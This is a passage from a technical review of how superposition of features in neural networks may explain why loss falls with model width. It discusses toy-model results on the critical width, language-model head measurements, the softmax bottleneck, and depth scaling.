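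The mean squared overlap among the strongly represented features was close to the Welch bound, but random vectors would also come close. The variation in overlap size is more informative. It is zero in an equiangular tight frame, and in most of the trained models it was much smaller than among random vectors, especially when the features had similar frequencies. Training had therefore moved the vectors towards equal overlaps without forming a perfect equiangular tight frame.

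The number of strongly represented features was roughly m²/2, or all n features once m²/2 exceeded n. With 1,000 features, this means about 50 at a width of 10, about 760 at a width of 39, and all of them from a width of about 45. These numbers are far above the width m and close to Gerzon's bound. Liu and colleagues concluded that training arranges as many frequent features as possible with small, nearly equal overlaps, and leaves the rare features with larger ones.

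The match with m²/2 is an observation, and it relies on length 1 as the dividing line, which may be specific to these models. Guo and colleagues trained models with mildly uneven frequencies, and in those with full representation, the more frequent features had slightly shorter vectors. Their analysis suggests this is because frequent features receive less interference, so they need a smaller negative bias and less length to compensate for it. A long vector therefore does not reliably indicate a well-represented feature in every model.

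### When frequencies are very uneven

Shi and colleagues point out that the argument for 1/m assumes the vectors point roughly evenly in all directions. If a few features account for nearly all activity, an even arrangement wastes space on features that rarely appear. In the extreme case from Liu and colleagues' slides, α is infinite and only the first feature occurs, so the model can represent it perfectly and has no loss. The exponent must move away from 1 somewhere between equal frequencies and this extreme.

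In the small models it rose once α exceeded about 1.5. Liu and colleagues explain the increase with the two groups of features. The strongly represented ones have squared overlaps of about 1/m and contribute a loss that falls as 1/m. The weakly represented ones share a narrow range of directions, so they overlap little with the strong group but heavily with each other. In the worst case, the error from each active feature in this crowded group does not shrink with width at all. The group's loss is then proportional to its total frequency:

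Σ_{i>m²/2} p_i ∝ 1/m^(2(α−1))

This is the sum for weak superposition with a different starting point. Dropped features begin at rank m, whereas weakly represented ones begin at about m²/2, and squaring the width doubles the exponent from α − 1 to 2(α − 1). The predicted exponent is 1 at α = 1.5 and 2 at α = 2, where doubling the width would cut the loss to a quarter. An earlier draft of the paper summarized the measured exponents as

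α_m ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The draft's rule described the data fairly well, but it does not follow from adding the two losses. In a sum of two power laws, the one that falls more slowly dominates at large widths, so the exponent should be the smaller of the two. The draft said that optimization selects whichever group gives the faster decline, but training lowers the loss at one width and does not compare exponents across widths. A more plausible partial explanation is that when feature frequencies fall steeply, training reduces the errors of the most common features first, which leaves mainly the errors of rare ones. Liu and colleagues describe the rule as an observation and say that they cannot predict where the transition occurs. In the slides, the sum over features beyond rank m²/2 has a question mark next to it.

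They also tested whether crowding in the strong group is the only cause of the steeper decline. With 1,000 features and widths from 50 to 150, m²/2 is at least 1,250, so the strong group has room for every feature. If crowding were the only cause, the exponent should have stayed near 1 for every α. It did for α below 1.5. For larger α it still rose, though by less than 2(α − 1) predicts. Crowding may contribute to the increase, but it can't be the whole cause.

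Overlaps measured across all features also fit poorly with a sharp division into two groups. In the strongly superposed models, the mean squared overlap was sometimes above 1/m, but it fell in proportion to 1/m even at large α, where the loss fell faster. The two rates can differ because the loss gives more weight to frequent features, while a plain average over pairs does not. Liu and colleagues suggest that the space a feature occupies may decrease gradually with its frequency. The overlaps of the most frequent features could then shrink faster than the average, and so could the loss.

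Guo and colleagues refined this idea by calculating an effective number of dimensions for each feature. These numbers add up to the width m, and the interference a feature receives is inversely proportional to its share. With 10,000 equally frequent features and a width of 1,000, each feature has a tenth of a dimension. When the frequencies become slightly uneven, the arrangement with the lowest loss gives more space to common features and less to rare ones, and the total loss falls. The calculation is accurate only for small departures from equal frequencies, so it supports the idea that the space is divided gradually but does not predict the exponent at α = 2.

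## When a model represents every feature: the critical width

The argument for a loss of 1/m applies only to a model that represents nearly all of its features. Liu and colleagues ensured this with a rule that pulled every vector towards length 1, but ordinary training has no such rule. Premise 2 therefore requires an explanation of why a model that only minimizes its error would end up in strong superposition. Guo and colleagues give one for the toy model. Dropping a feature adds a fixed amount to the loss, however wide the model is, whereas representing it causes interference that shrinks with width. Above a critical width, m*, the model achieves its lowest loss by representing every feature.

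### Partial and full representation

Guo and colleagues trained the network without weight decay. Every feature started with a random vector of length 1, so a feature was missing at the end only if training had shrunk its vector. This shrinking produced the separate group of near-zero vectors in narrow models, even though all features were equally frequent. Wider models kept more features, until that group disappeared. The critical width is the smallest width at which the vector lengths form a single group. Models at least this wide represent every feature.

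To count represented features without choosing a cut-off, they used

r = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴

where s_i is the length of vector i. If k vectors have the same length and all others are zero, r equals k. Because r exceeded m at every width, vectors overlapped on both sides of m*, and partial representation is not the ideal weak regime.

### The approximation

The calculation treats all features as equally frequent, with p = E/n the probability that a given one is active. It has four steps.

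1. Suppose that r features have vectors of the same length s and the same bias b, and that the other n − r have no vector.

2. An unrepresented feature costs about p(v̄² + σ_v²), where v̄ and σ_v² are the mean and variance of the strength of an active feature. With strengths between 0 and 2, this is the familiar (4/3)p.

3. Replace the interference in each represented feature's readout with Gaussian noise. Its variance is v̄² + σ_v² times the number of active represented features times the Welch bound for r vectors.

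4. Find the s and b that give the lowest loss for each r, then the r that gives the lowest loss overall.

The last step can be done numerically, but there is a formula for the limit in which E is large, m is much larger than E, and n is much larger than m. If the bias is β standard deviations of the noise below zero, a larger β blocks more noise in the readouts of inactive features but distorts the active ones more. Only a fraction p of features is active, so blocking noise matters more until the chance of noise getting through is about as small as p. This happens near β = √(2 ln(n/E)), which produces the logarithm in the results below.

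Almost all the remaining error then comes from active features. Slightly longer vectors compensate for the bias at the average strength but not for variation around that average. The resulting loss per represented feature is

L_rep ≈ (2σ_v² E² r / (n² m)) ln(n/E)

Adding up this loss over r features gives a total proportional to r², because each additional feature both receives interference and causes it. The loss from dropped features falls only linearly as r grows. The sum of the two is lowest at an r proportional to m, and this r reaches n at

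m* = (4σ_v² / (v̄² + σ_v²)) E ln(n/E)

For strengths between 0 and 2, v̄ is 1 and σ_v² is 1/3, so the factor in front is 1 and m* = E ln(n/E). The critical width grows almost in proportion to the number of active features but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

m* is twice the width at which the loss on a feature is the same whether the model represents it or drops it. Just above that smaller width, giving a feature a vector would reduce the loss on that feature, but the added interference would increase the total loss on the others by more.

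### The loss on each side

Guo and colleagues average the squared error over the n features instead of summing it. In their units, the loss well below the critical width is

L ≈ (E/n)(v̄² + σ_v²)

which hardly depends on width, because most features are missing. Well above it, the loss is

L ≈ (2σ_v² E² / (mn)) ln(n/E)

which falls as 1/m. Multiplying either formula by n gives the summed loss used for the earlier toy models.

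For n = 10,000 and E = 50, ln(n/E) is about 5.3 and the predicted critical width is 265. The table gives values from the simplified formulas, with the loss summed over features. The last column is the local width exponent, the downward slope of the loss on logarithmic axes.

| Width m | Share of features represented | Summed loss | Local width exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 60 | 0.10 |
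| 132 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.33 |
| 265 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 8.8 | 1 |

At the critical width, the loss is exactly half the 66.7 it would be if the model represented no features. The curve has no jump or corner there, but its exponent rises from almost 0 to 1 as the width approaches m*. A power law fitted to widths on both sides of m* would have an exponent between 0 and 1, even though interference scales as 1/m throughout. Observing an exponent of 1 therefore requires both a strong-superposition regime and widths that all lie within it.

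### Comparison with trained models

Guo and colleagues report that their trained models for this example represent every feature at widths of 350 and above, about a third more than the predicted 265. The numerical version of the approximation closely matches the measured number of represented features and the measured loss, though it slightly overestimates the loss in wide models. Repeated runs with ten random seeds gave nearly identical results, and training for longer did not change them.

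The closed formula is less reliable than the near match suggests. It implies that a partially representing model stores a constant number of features per dimension, about 38 in this example, but in trained models this number peaks around the transition. The formula also implies that m* shrinks to zero if all active features have the same strength, because longer vectors could then compensate for the bias completely. In the experiments, with 16 active features, m* grew when the strengths became more uniform. The numerical version reproduces this trend, so the error comes from the simplification behind the closed formula. The experiments support the growth of m* with E ln(n/E), but not the factor in front.

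In a control experiment, Guo and colleagues froze all vectors at random directions and trained only two numbers, a common length and a common bias. This model can't drop individual features, but its loss had the same trend and a similar bend. A bend in a loss curve is therefore weak evidence of a critical width by itself, and identifying that width requires looking at the vectors.

### What symmetry had already established

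Cowsik and colleagues had found the loss at both ends of this range two years earlier. They started by observing that in large trained models with equally frequent features, all features looked statistically alike. Each had about the same self-readout (the factor by which its own strength is scaled in the output), bias and amount of noise. The thousands of weights therefore affect the loss only through these three numbers, and the width limits only the noise.

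For feature strengths between 0 and 1, they showed that the loss per feature starts at about p/3 when m is much smaller than E, which is the loss from reading every feature as absent. When m is much larger than E, they derived upper and lower bounds on the loss of order p²n/m, up to logarithmic factors. Substituting p = E/n gives E²/(mn), the same dependence on E, m and n as in the later formula.

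Their assumption rules out partial representation, because in a symmetric model all features weaken together. They did see uneven self-readouts when features were rare and the model was narrow, but mainly in small networks, and they suggested that the small size was the cause. The split that Guo and colleagues found with 10,000 features indicates that large networks can also break the symmetry when the model is narrow. The newer work adds the transition between the two ends and an estimate of where it occurs.

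### The link to compressed sensing

The expression E ln(n/E) also appears in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a long, mostly zero list from a few measurements. If k of the n entries are nonzero, on the order of k ln(n/k) random linear measurements are enough. The logarithm reflects the number of ways to choose which k entries are nonzero, because the logarithm of that number is roughly k ln(n/k) when k is much smaller than n.

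The two problems differ in the readout. Compressed sensing searches for the sparsest list that fits the measurements and can recover it exactly. The toy model uses a single matrix and a ReLU, and Cowsik and colleagues stress that this always leaves some error in the strengths. This difference is why Shi and colleagues organize their survey around the readout. A purely linear readout that must work for every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while sparse optimization needs a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

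Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU readout, a width on the order of E ln(n) is enough for random inputs. They also proved that a guarantee for every possible input requires the width to grow with the square of the number of active features. An equiangular tight frame of 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, if one exists, would handle any 17 active features but not every set of 18. The training loss is an average over inputs, so the result for random inputs is the relevant one.

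Guo and colleagues cite this work for the idea that representing every feature stops being worthwhile at the same width at which a thresholding readout stops working. The theorem for random inputs shows only that a sufficiently large width works, not that a smaller one fails, and its explicit constants are loose. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, a 99% guarantee needs a width of at least 5,800, compared with a predicted m* of 265. The theorem also takes the vectors as given, so it can't establish which features training will keep. The critical width remains an approximation supported by experiments.

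### Uneven frequencies and correlated features

The critical width rises when some features are more common than others. Giving a rare feature a vector reduces error only a little, because the model seldom needs it, but noise can leak into its readout on any input. Training therefore adds features roughly in order of frequency, and the rarest need the widest model. Uneven frequencies also lower the loss, because common features can take up more of the space.

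Guo and colleagues observed both effects with 10,000 features, 10 of them active on average. The basic approximation reproduces the rise in m* but not the fall in loss. It treats all represented features alike, so its formula for wide models depends only on the average frequency. If the space per feature is allowed to vary, the approximation predicts that loss falls but gets the size of the fall wrong, because even a data exponent α of 0.2 makes the most common feature about five times as frequent as the average.

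The critical width is not well defined when α is much above 1. At α = 2, the vector lengths decrease continuously with rank, so no gap separates represented features from dropped ones. Zipf's law, at α = 1, is near the edge of the theory's range. It also conflicts with the assumption that many independent features are active at once. The most common feature can't appear in more than 100% of inputs, and for 10,000 features with Zipf frequencies, this limits E, the average number of active features per input, to about 9.8. With a million features, the limit would still be only about 14.

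Features in real text also tend to occur together. Guo and colleagues studied a simple form of this, in which some inputs contain many more active features than others but no particular features are linked. Greater variation in the number of active features raised both the critical width and the loss at widths above it. Inputs with many active features produce more interference, so a width estimated from the average number alone is too small.

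### How the loss depends on activation density

The formula for wide models appears to contradict an earlier result. Liu and colleagues found that the loss under strong superposition grew roughly in proportion to E, whereas the formula predicts that it grows as E² ln(n/E), which is almost quadratic. With 10,000 features and a width of 1,000, doubling E from 50 to 100 raises the predicted loss about 3.5 times. Below the critical width, where most of the loss comes from missing features, the same change only doubles the predicted loss.

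Partial representation does not explain why Liu and colleagues saw loss grow in proportion to E. Their plot of loss against E used 1,000 features and a width of 63, which is above the critical width m*. The formula for equal frequencies puts m* at no more than 37 for the densities they tried. Their training rule also kept every feature represented. Over their range of E, from 1 to about 7.5, the wide-model formula would give a 40-fold increase in loss, while proportional growth would give a 7.5-fold increase.

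A more likely reason is that this range lies outside the limit in which the quadratic formula holds. When inputs rarely contain more than one active feature, each active feature adds about the same error, so the loss is proportional to E. When inputs contain many, each active feature also interferes with reading the others, so the error per active feature grows with E. Densities from 1 to 7.5 span the transition between these cases. Most of the models Guo and colleagues describe had between 10 and 64 active features.

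The feature frequencies also differed, since Liu and colleagues varied E under Zipf's law, where the ten most common of 1,000 features account for 39% of all activity. A model can keep these few features well separated, which limits how fast interference grows. Testing both explanations would require raising E well beyond 10 with equal frequencies and the same training rule that Liu and colleagues used.

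The two results disagree about the coefficient of the power law but agree on its exponent, since in both the loss falls as 1/m in wide models. But E also determines the width at which that decline begins. The finding that the exponent doesn't depend on activation density can hold only for models that are wide enough to represent every feature, or that a training rule forces to do so.

### A test by distillation

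For a language model, the critical width depends on the number of features, n, and the number active at once, E, and nobody knows either well. If a model had a million features, a width of 4,096 would be enough to represent all of them as long as no more than about 545 were active at once. With ten million features, the limit would be about 405. Estimates of the critical width depend much more on E than on n.

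In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) tried to measure both numbers in Pythia-410M, a language model with a width of 1,024. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In layer 12 they counted 28,665 features in use, with about 218 active at a time. The same expression, E ln(n/E), gives a critical width of 1,065, just above the model's width. For two other layers, it gives 1,147 and 1,186.

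These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. Its dictionary had 32,768 entries, so it could not have found more features than that, and the experimenters chose a penalty that influences how many are active. For layer 8, the paper lists 235 active features in one place and about 7,400 in another. The larger number would put the critical width above 10,000.

They then trained five "student" models, each as wide as Pythia-410M or narrower, to imitate its output probabilities, a method called distillation. All had 24 layers, like the original. Assuming that a student keeps the most important features and loses the rest completely, they calculated how much feature importance a student of each width would lose. They compared this with the remaining mismatch between the student's and the original's predictions.

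| Student width | Features that fit, by the formula | Predicted loss of importance | Measured mismatch per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

Wider students did better, as predicted. A straight line through the five points, 8.97 times the prediction plus 0.623, accounts for 99.3% of the variance. Without the added constant, the prediction fits badly. Sarkar and Deka attribute the constant to the students' architecture. But the widest student has the same width and depth as the original model, so in principle it could copy the original exactly. Its mismatch of 0.586 more likely reflects training that stopped too early, after about 490 million tokens. This may also account for part of the mismatch in the narrower students.

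The experiment can't locate a critical width, because all five students are narrower than 1,065. A smooth power law in width plus a constant fits the same points slightly better than the line based on dropped features. The theorem behind the prediction has only a proof sketch, which assumes that the hidden layer is the main bottleneck. The theorem also assumes that the features that fit have no error, so the predicted loss is zero above the critical width. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, interference continues above that width and falls as 1/m, and the superposition account of scaling depends on the resulting loss.

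Sarkar and Deka also tested whether the students had lost broad concepts, such as whether a text is in French or contains code. A simple classifier could still detect all six tested concepts from the hidden states of the narrowest student, with an average change in accuracy of 1.3 percentage points. If narrow students do drop features, the dropped features are probably rare and specific, as the theory would predict. But broad concepts could also survive if the students kept every feature and only the interference grew.

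## Do language models fit the account?

The toy model shows how strong superposition would affect the loss, but finding out whether language models are in that regime requires measuring them. Liu and colleagues examined openly available models from the GPT-2 (OpenAI), OPT (Meta), Pythia (EleutherAI) and Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

### Measurements on the language-model head

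Comparing these models with the toy model requires a list of features and a vector for each. Liu and colleagues treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its row in the language-model head as its vector. The head resembles the toy model's readout, which also has one row per feature. The vocabularies contain about 50,000 tokens, or about 150,000 for Qwen2.5, so every model has more tokens than dimensions. The largest OPT model, which has a width of 9,216, has only five or six times as many tokens as dimensions.

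No row had a length near zero, so by the toy model's criterion the language models had dropped no tokens. This is weaker evidence than in the toy model, where the model treats a feature with a zero row as absent. The heads of these four families have no biases, and softmax does not turn a score of zero into a probability of zero, so to make a rare token unlikely in every context, the model has to give it a row that produces low scores. A token could therefore have a long row even if the model had never learned when to predict it. GPT-2 and OPT also use the same matrix to encode the tokens they read, which is another reason their rows would not shrink to zero.

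Liu and colleagues scaled the rows to length 1 and found that the mean squared overlap was near 1/m and fell as models got wider. They did not fit an exponent to the values, which were noisy. If the rows of rare tokens only kept those tokens' scores low, those rows would point in roughly the same direction and overlap heavily. The overlaps and the lengths together make it likely that most tokens have their own directions.

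Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, as Zipf's law would suggest. At that value, the toy model predicts a width exponent of 1 under strong superposition and a loss that falls with the logarithm of the width under weak superposition. Fitting a power law plus a constant to a logarithm gives an exponent close to 0, so a fit to real losses should give very different exponents in the two regimes.

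### The fitted exponent

Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on four datasets and fitted the losses to

L = C/m^α_m + constant

with 18 parameters in total. All models shared the same C and α_m, and each of the 16 combinations of family and dataset had its own constant. These constants absorb the unpredictability of each text, as well as any difference between families that does not depend on width. The fit gave α_m = 0.91 ± 0.04, which is far from the logarithm of weak superposition and about two standard errors below 1.

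Sharing C and α_m makes the fit a stricter test than 16 separate curves would be. It also means that some families have little effect on the fitted exponent. GPT-2, for example, comes in only four sizes, with widths from 768 to 1,600, and could hardly determine an exponent and a constant by itself.

The exponent is sensitive to the constants. Suppose that the part of the loss due to width is 0.8 at a width of 1,000 and falls exactly as 1/m, to 0.1 at a width of 8,000. The average exponent between these widths would appear to be 0.83 if the fitted constant were too low by 0.05, and 1.30 if it were too high by the same amount.

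A separate fit to Pythia shows that a width exponent near 1 depends on letting the constants vary. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to Pythia models of 410 million parameters and above. They kept the original Chinchilla values for the irreducible loss and the data term, and obtained an exponent of 0.246 in the number of parameters. From the 410-million to the 12-billion model, Pythia's width grows fivefold and its parameter count about 29-fold, so this corresponds to a width exponent of only about 0.5. That is not a better estimate than 0.91, because the irreducible loss they used came from different text and a different tokenizer.

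Godey and colleagues also found that Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. The smaller models finished training with losses about 8% higher than the curve fitted to the larger models predicted. Including such models in a fit makes the loss appear to fall faster with size, and the cause may be specific to how these models were trained.

### Width, depth and the Chinchilla models

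In all four families, wider models are usually deeper too. GPT-2 goes from 12 layers to 48 while its width only about doubles. Larger models also use more computation in training, even when every model in a family reads the same number of tokens. If width is the only variable in a fit, its measured effect includes the effects of everything else that changes with it. Liu and colleagues say in their slides that they focused first on the loss due to representation. The slides also include a fit with a separate term for depth, which gives a width exponent of 0.98.

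The second exponent, 0.88, has the same problem. Liu and colleagues derived it from the Chinchilla models, whose parameter count N grows roughly as m^2.52. The size term in the Chinchilla formula falls as 1/N^0.35, so in terms of width it falls as

1/m^(2.52 × 0.35) ≈ 1/m^0.88

The standard error of 0.02 on the parameter exponent becomes about 0.05 here, so the result is within two or three standard errors of 1.

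This calculation converts an exponent for the number of parameters, N, into one for width, m, and it would give 0.88 even if the loss depended only on N. The conversion factor depends on how the developers shaped their models. At a fixed depth, N grows as m², and the same parameter exponent would give 0.70. If depth grew in proportion to width, it would give 1.05. In the Chinchilla models, depth grows roughly as the square root of width, which gives the intermediate value of 0.88.

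The two exponents are therefore compatible with the superposition account, but neither isolates the effect of width. Some other theories of scaling also allow an exponent of 1.

### From squared error to cross-entropy

The toy model's 1/m law applies to squared error, whereas a language model's loss is cross-entropy, a negative log-probability. An expansion in small overlaps extends the argument to cross-entropy.

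Suppose that in some context one token has probability p and the other n − 1 tokens share the rest equally. The hidden state points along the likely token's row, and all rows have the same length. Let a be that length multiplied by the length of the hidden state. The likely token then gets a score of a, and every other token j gets a·o_j, where o_j is its overlap with the likely token. If the overlaps average zero, the expected loss is

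L = −pa + ln(e^a + Σ_j e^(a·o_j))

For small overlaps, each term in the sum is approximately 1 + a·o_j + a²o_j²/2. The linear parts cancel, and the squared parts average a²/(2m). Compared with a head without overlaps, the loss is higher by

ΔL ≈ (1 − p)a²/(2m)

This extra loss falls as 1/m only if a stays about the same as the width changes. If a grew as √m, the extra loss would not shrink at all. There is some reason to expect a to stay constant, because without overlaps the best value is

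a = ln(p(n − 1)/(1 − p))

which depends on the text and the vocabulary but not on the width. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and p = 1/2, a is about 10.8. The extra loss is then 0.029 at a width of 1,000 and 0.015 at 2,000.

The argument fails when the next token is certain, because a longer hidden state then always lowers the loss, so there is no best a. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that even a two-dimensional head can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary. They place the head's rows at different points on a circle and adjust the length of the hidden state. The overlap between token vectors therefore limits how low the loss can go mainly where several continuations are possible.

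The calculation also assumes that overlaps are unrelated to meaning. But a trained model can place tokens that suit the same contexts close together, in which case some of what the calculation counts as interference is correct prediction. If "cat" and "dog" are often plausible in the same contexts, a model loses little by raising both scores together.

The expansion gives the right exponent but predicts only a small loss. For a vocabulary of 50,000, (1 − p)a² never exceeds about 71, so at Chinchilla's width of 8,192 the extra loss is at most about 0.004. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, finite model size adds 0.082, nearly 20 times as much. The simple case has only one active feature, and more active features would cause more interference. But if interference explains most of the 0.082, most of that interference is probably between features other than output tokens.

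### Tokens as a stand-in for features

Liu and colleagues call the mapping from tokens to features naive in their slides. A hidden state also has to carry information such as the topic, the grammar of an unfinished sentence, or which person a pronoun refers to, and much of this affects later tokens. The head shows only how the final hidden state becomes scores for the next token.

One can defend the mapping by pointing out that abstract features would make superposition stronger, because they add to the number of features. The 1/m law does not depend on that number once it is large enough, so a result that holds for tokens alone should also hold when abstract features are included.

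This defense works better for the overlaps than for premise 2, that the model represents nearly all of its features. A language model has to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary, so each token needs a row, but the model does not have to represent every abstract feature. It could keep all 50,000 tokens and still drop many rare facts or concepts, which the row lengths cannot rule out. Part of its loss would then scale as it does under weak superposition.

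### Random vectors pass the overlap test too

An untrained head would pass the overlap test, because its weights are usually random and random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m.

The test can still fail, for example if tokens collapse into clusters or a few directions dominate the head. Godey and colleagues saw the second case in small Pythia models. They tracked the head's singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of m perpendicular directions. In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, these values became more equal during training and then changed abruptly, leaving one much larger than the rest. Larger models did not show this abrupt change.

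Rows of equal length have the lowest possible average overlap when they form a tight frame, which requires equal singular values. The small heads therefore first moved towards that minimum and then away from it. The collapse can raise the average substantially. At a width of 768, one direction carrying a tenth of the total squared length raises the mean squared overlap from 0.0013 to about 0.011. Some of the noise in the overlap measurements could come from effects like this.

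A stricter test would compare the spread of the overlaps with that of random vectors, since training made the overlaps more equal in the toy model. Comparing each head with its weights before training would also show whether training had arranged the vectors or left them nearly random. The 1/m law would hold either way, but an overlap near 1/m is weak evidence that the interference causes the loss.

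### The softmax bottleneck

The softmax bottleneck is an older explanation of why a narrow head might limit a language model. If we put the scores for every token in every context into a table, the head can only produce tables of rank m or less, which means that all the patterns of scores must be combinations of at most m of them. Yang and colleagues showed in 2018 that a model cannot match the true probabilities in every context if these require a higher rank.

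Both explanations start from too many rows in too few dimensions, but they can predict different exponents. If a head of rank m reproduces the m most important patterns and loses the rest, its loss depends on how quickly the importance of the patterns declines. The exponent would then come from the data, as it does under weak superposition. Godey and colleagues derived an upper bound on the loss of this kind, though they describe the relation as not particularly strong. They also estimated the patterns in real text from counts of five-token sequences. The approximation error halved with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions but became negligible only beyond 10,000 to 15,000.

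To separate the effect of the head from that of the rest of the network, Godey and Artzi trained eight models, each with six layers and a width of 4,096, on about 11 billion tokens each. The head compressed the hidden state to D numbers and computed the scores from those, with D ranging from 32 to 4,096 across the models. The token vectors therefore shared a space of D dimensions, while the layers below kept their full width. If tokens are the features, varying D mainly changes how much they overlap.

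They report perplexities on Lambada, a benchmark in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The logarithm of the perplexity is the average loss on that word. The last column below shows a fit of a power law plus a constant to these losses.

| Rank D of the head | Perplexity | Loss on the last word | Fitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 406.56 | 6.01 | 6.01 |
| 64 | 129.72 | 4.87 | 4.86 |
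| 128 | 73.17 | 4.29 | 4.25 |
| 256 | 47.94 | 3.87 | 3.93 |
| 512 | 43.29 | 3.77 | 3.76 |
| 1,024 | 38.06 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 2,048 | 37.58 | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| 4,096 | 37.27 | 3.62 | 3.59 |

The fitted exponent is 0.92, and the perplexities from two earlier points in training give 0.92 and 0.94. This is encouraging for the superposition account, since depth was the same in all eight models. But there was only one model per rank, and the exponent depends largely on the smallest ranks, which are far below the width of any practical model.

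Based on the same numbers, the head seems to contribute little to the scaling of large models. Raising the rank from 1,024 to 4,096 lowered the loss by only 0.02, close to the maximum of 0.026 from the cross-entropy expansion. In the Chinchilla family, the fitted size term falls by about 0.36 between widths 1,024 and 4,096. The comparison is rough, because the first loss is for the last words of selected passages and the second is an average over ordinary text. Still, that difference alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 17.

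An earlier experiment by Godey and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They froze several trained models and gave them new heads of limited rank. Performance clearly suffered when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size, and they concluded that the head is not a major bottleneck for wider models. So if superposition causes most of the loss due to width, it probably does so inside the network, where Liu and colleagues made no measurements.

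Godey and Artzi interpret their results differently, as a training problem. The correction for each prediction starts as one number for each token in the vocabulary and passes back through the head, which reduces it to m numbers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, this step removed 95% to 99% of the correction's norm. To show that the problem is separate from what a head can express, they invented a language in which every text is one symbol repeated. A model of width 576 can in principle represent this language perfectly, but with 131,072 symbols it failed to learn the language at any learning rate they tried. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) also treats the head as a limit on both expression and training, and adds a second route for predictions and corrections to reduce both problems.

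On Lambada, the loss at rank 32 exceeded the loss at rank 4,096 by 2.39 after both 5 billion and 11 billion tokens. If slow training fully explained this gap, longer training might be expected to narrow it. The unchanged gap favors a lasting limit, but training only about doubled in length, and both mechanisms may contribute.

### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model returns the features it receives, whereas a language model has to compute new ones, for example by combining "the subject is plural" and "the verb comes next" into a prediction about the verb's ending. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features can require far more neurons than storing them.

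Adler and Shavit consider tasks such as computing many logical ANDs, each of which is true when two given inputs are both true. Storing k of these results can take as few as on the order of ln k neurons, if few are true at once. Computing them takes at least on the order of √(k ln k) neurons and k ln k parameters. A network with m neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/ln m features, far fewer than it could store. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to these lower bounds.

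As Shi and colleagues explain, the bound applies to a network design that must be able to perform any task in a large family when given the right parameters. It also assumes a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. A single specialized task may need fewer neurons, so the theorem does not set a limit for any particular language model. With the unknown constants set to 1, the bound would allow a network of width 4,096 to compute about two million features, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

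The result suggests another way for a model to lose features. If a network could compute only about m² features and dropped the rest, its loss would depend on how often the dropped features occur. With a data exponent α above 1, the width exponent would be about 2(α − 1). The interference law could then hold for the stored features while most of the loss came from the dropped ones.

Small networks trained to compute with features can also reach different solutions from those trained to store them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which a network had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features using only 50 neurons. Under squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When the loss weighted large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors almost evenly across the features. In one such network, each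 feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Whether a network keeps every feature depends on its task and its loss, so the toy model's results for storage may not hold for the layers of a transformer.

### Tests that are still missing

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues judge that the measurements support one interpretation of the language-model head but do not identify what causes the loss to scale throughout the network. They call for tests of whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or feature statistics change.

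A brief search found no study that repeated the overlap and exponent measurements on newer model families, or with features found by sparse autoencoders instead of tokens. Results from autoencoder features would depend on the autoencoder's settings, as the estimates of critical width for Pythia-410M did.

The search also found no experiment that changed the overlap between features inside a language model while keeping its width fixed. The closest is a preliminary attempt by Godey and Artzi to push the head towards orthogonality during training, which slowed learning. With 49,152 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is only about 8% below that of random directions. An intervention could increase the overlap by more than that. On the superposition account, doubling the mean squared overlap should raise the loss by about as much as halving the width.

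## Separating width from depth and training time

Without such an intervention, the case for premise 4, that width-limited loss is a leading part of what larger models remove, rests on splitting measured losses into parts. Liu and Gore do this with the formula

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where m is the width, ℓ the number of layers and L₀ the irreducible loss. The training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, because a step with a smaller learning rate changes the weights less. On their account, the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ depend on the data and the architecture, but the exponents do not.

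Superposition explains only the width term. The depth and time terms have separate explanations, and an error in either term would add loss to the width term or take loss away from it.

### Layers that average out errors

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a model could use its layers. Each layer might build more abstract features from the previous layer's features. The layers might take small steps along one smooth path, which a model with more layers would follow more accurately. Or many layers might independently attempt roughly the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel.

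Averaging over ℓ layers gives a loss that falls as 1/ℓ. Each layer supplies about 1/ℓ of the total change to the hidden state, with an error of similar size. If the errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. The loss depends on the square of this total, which is 1/ℓ. If the hidden state instead followed a smooth path through the layers, each layer's error would be only about 1/ℓ². Independent errors of that size would add up to about 1/ℓ^(3/2), and the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³.

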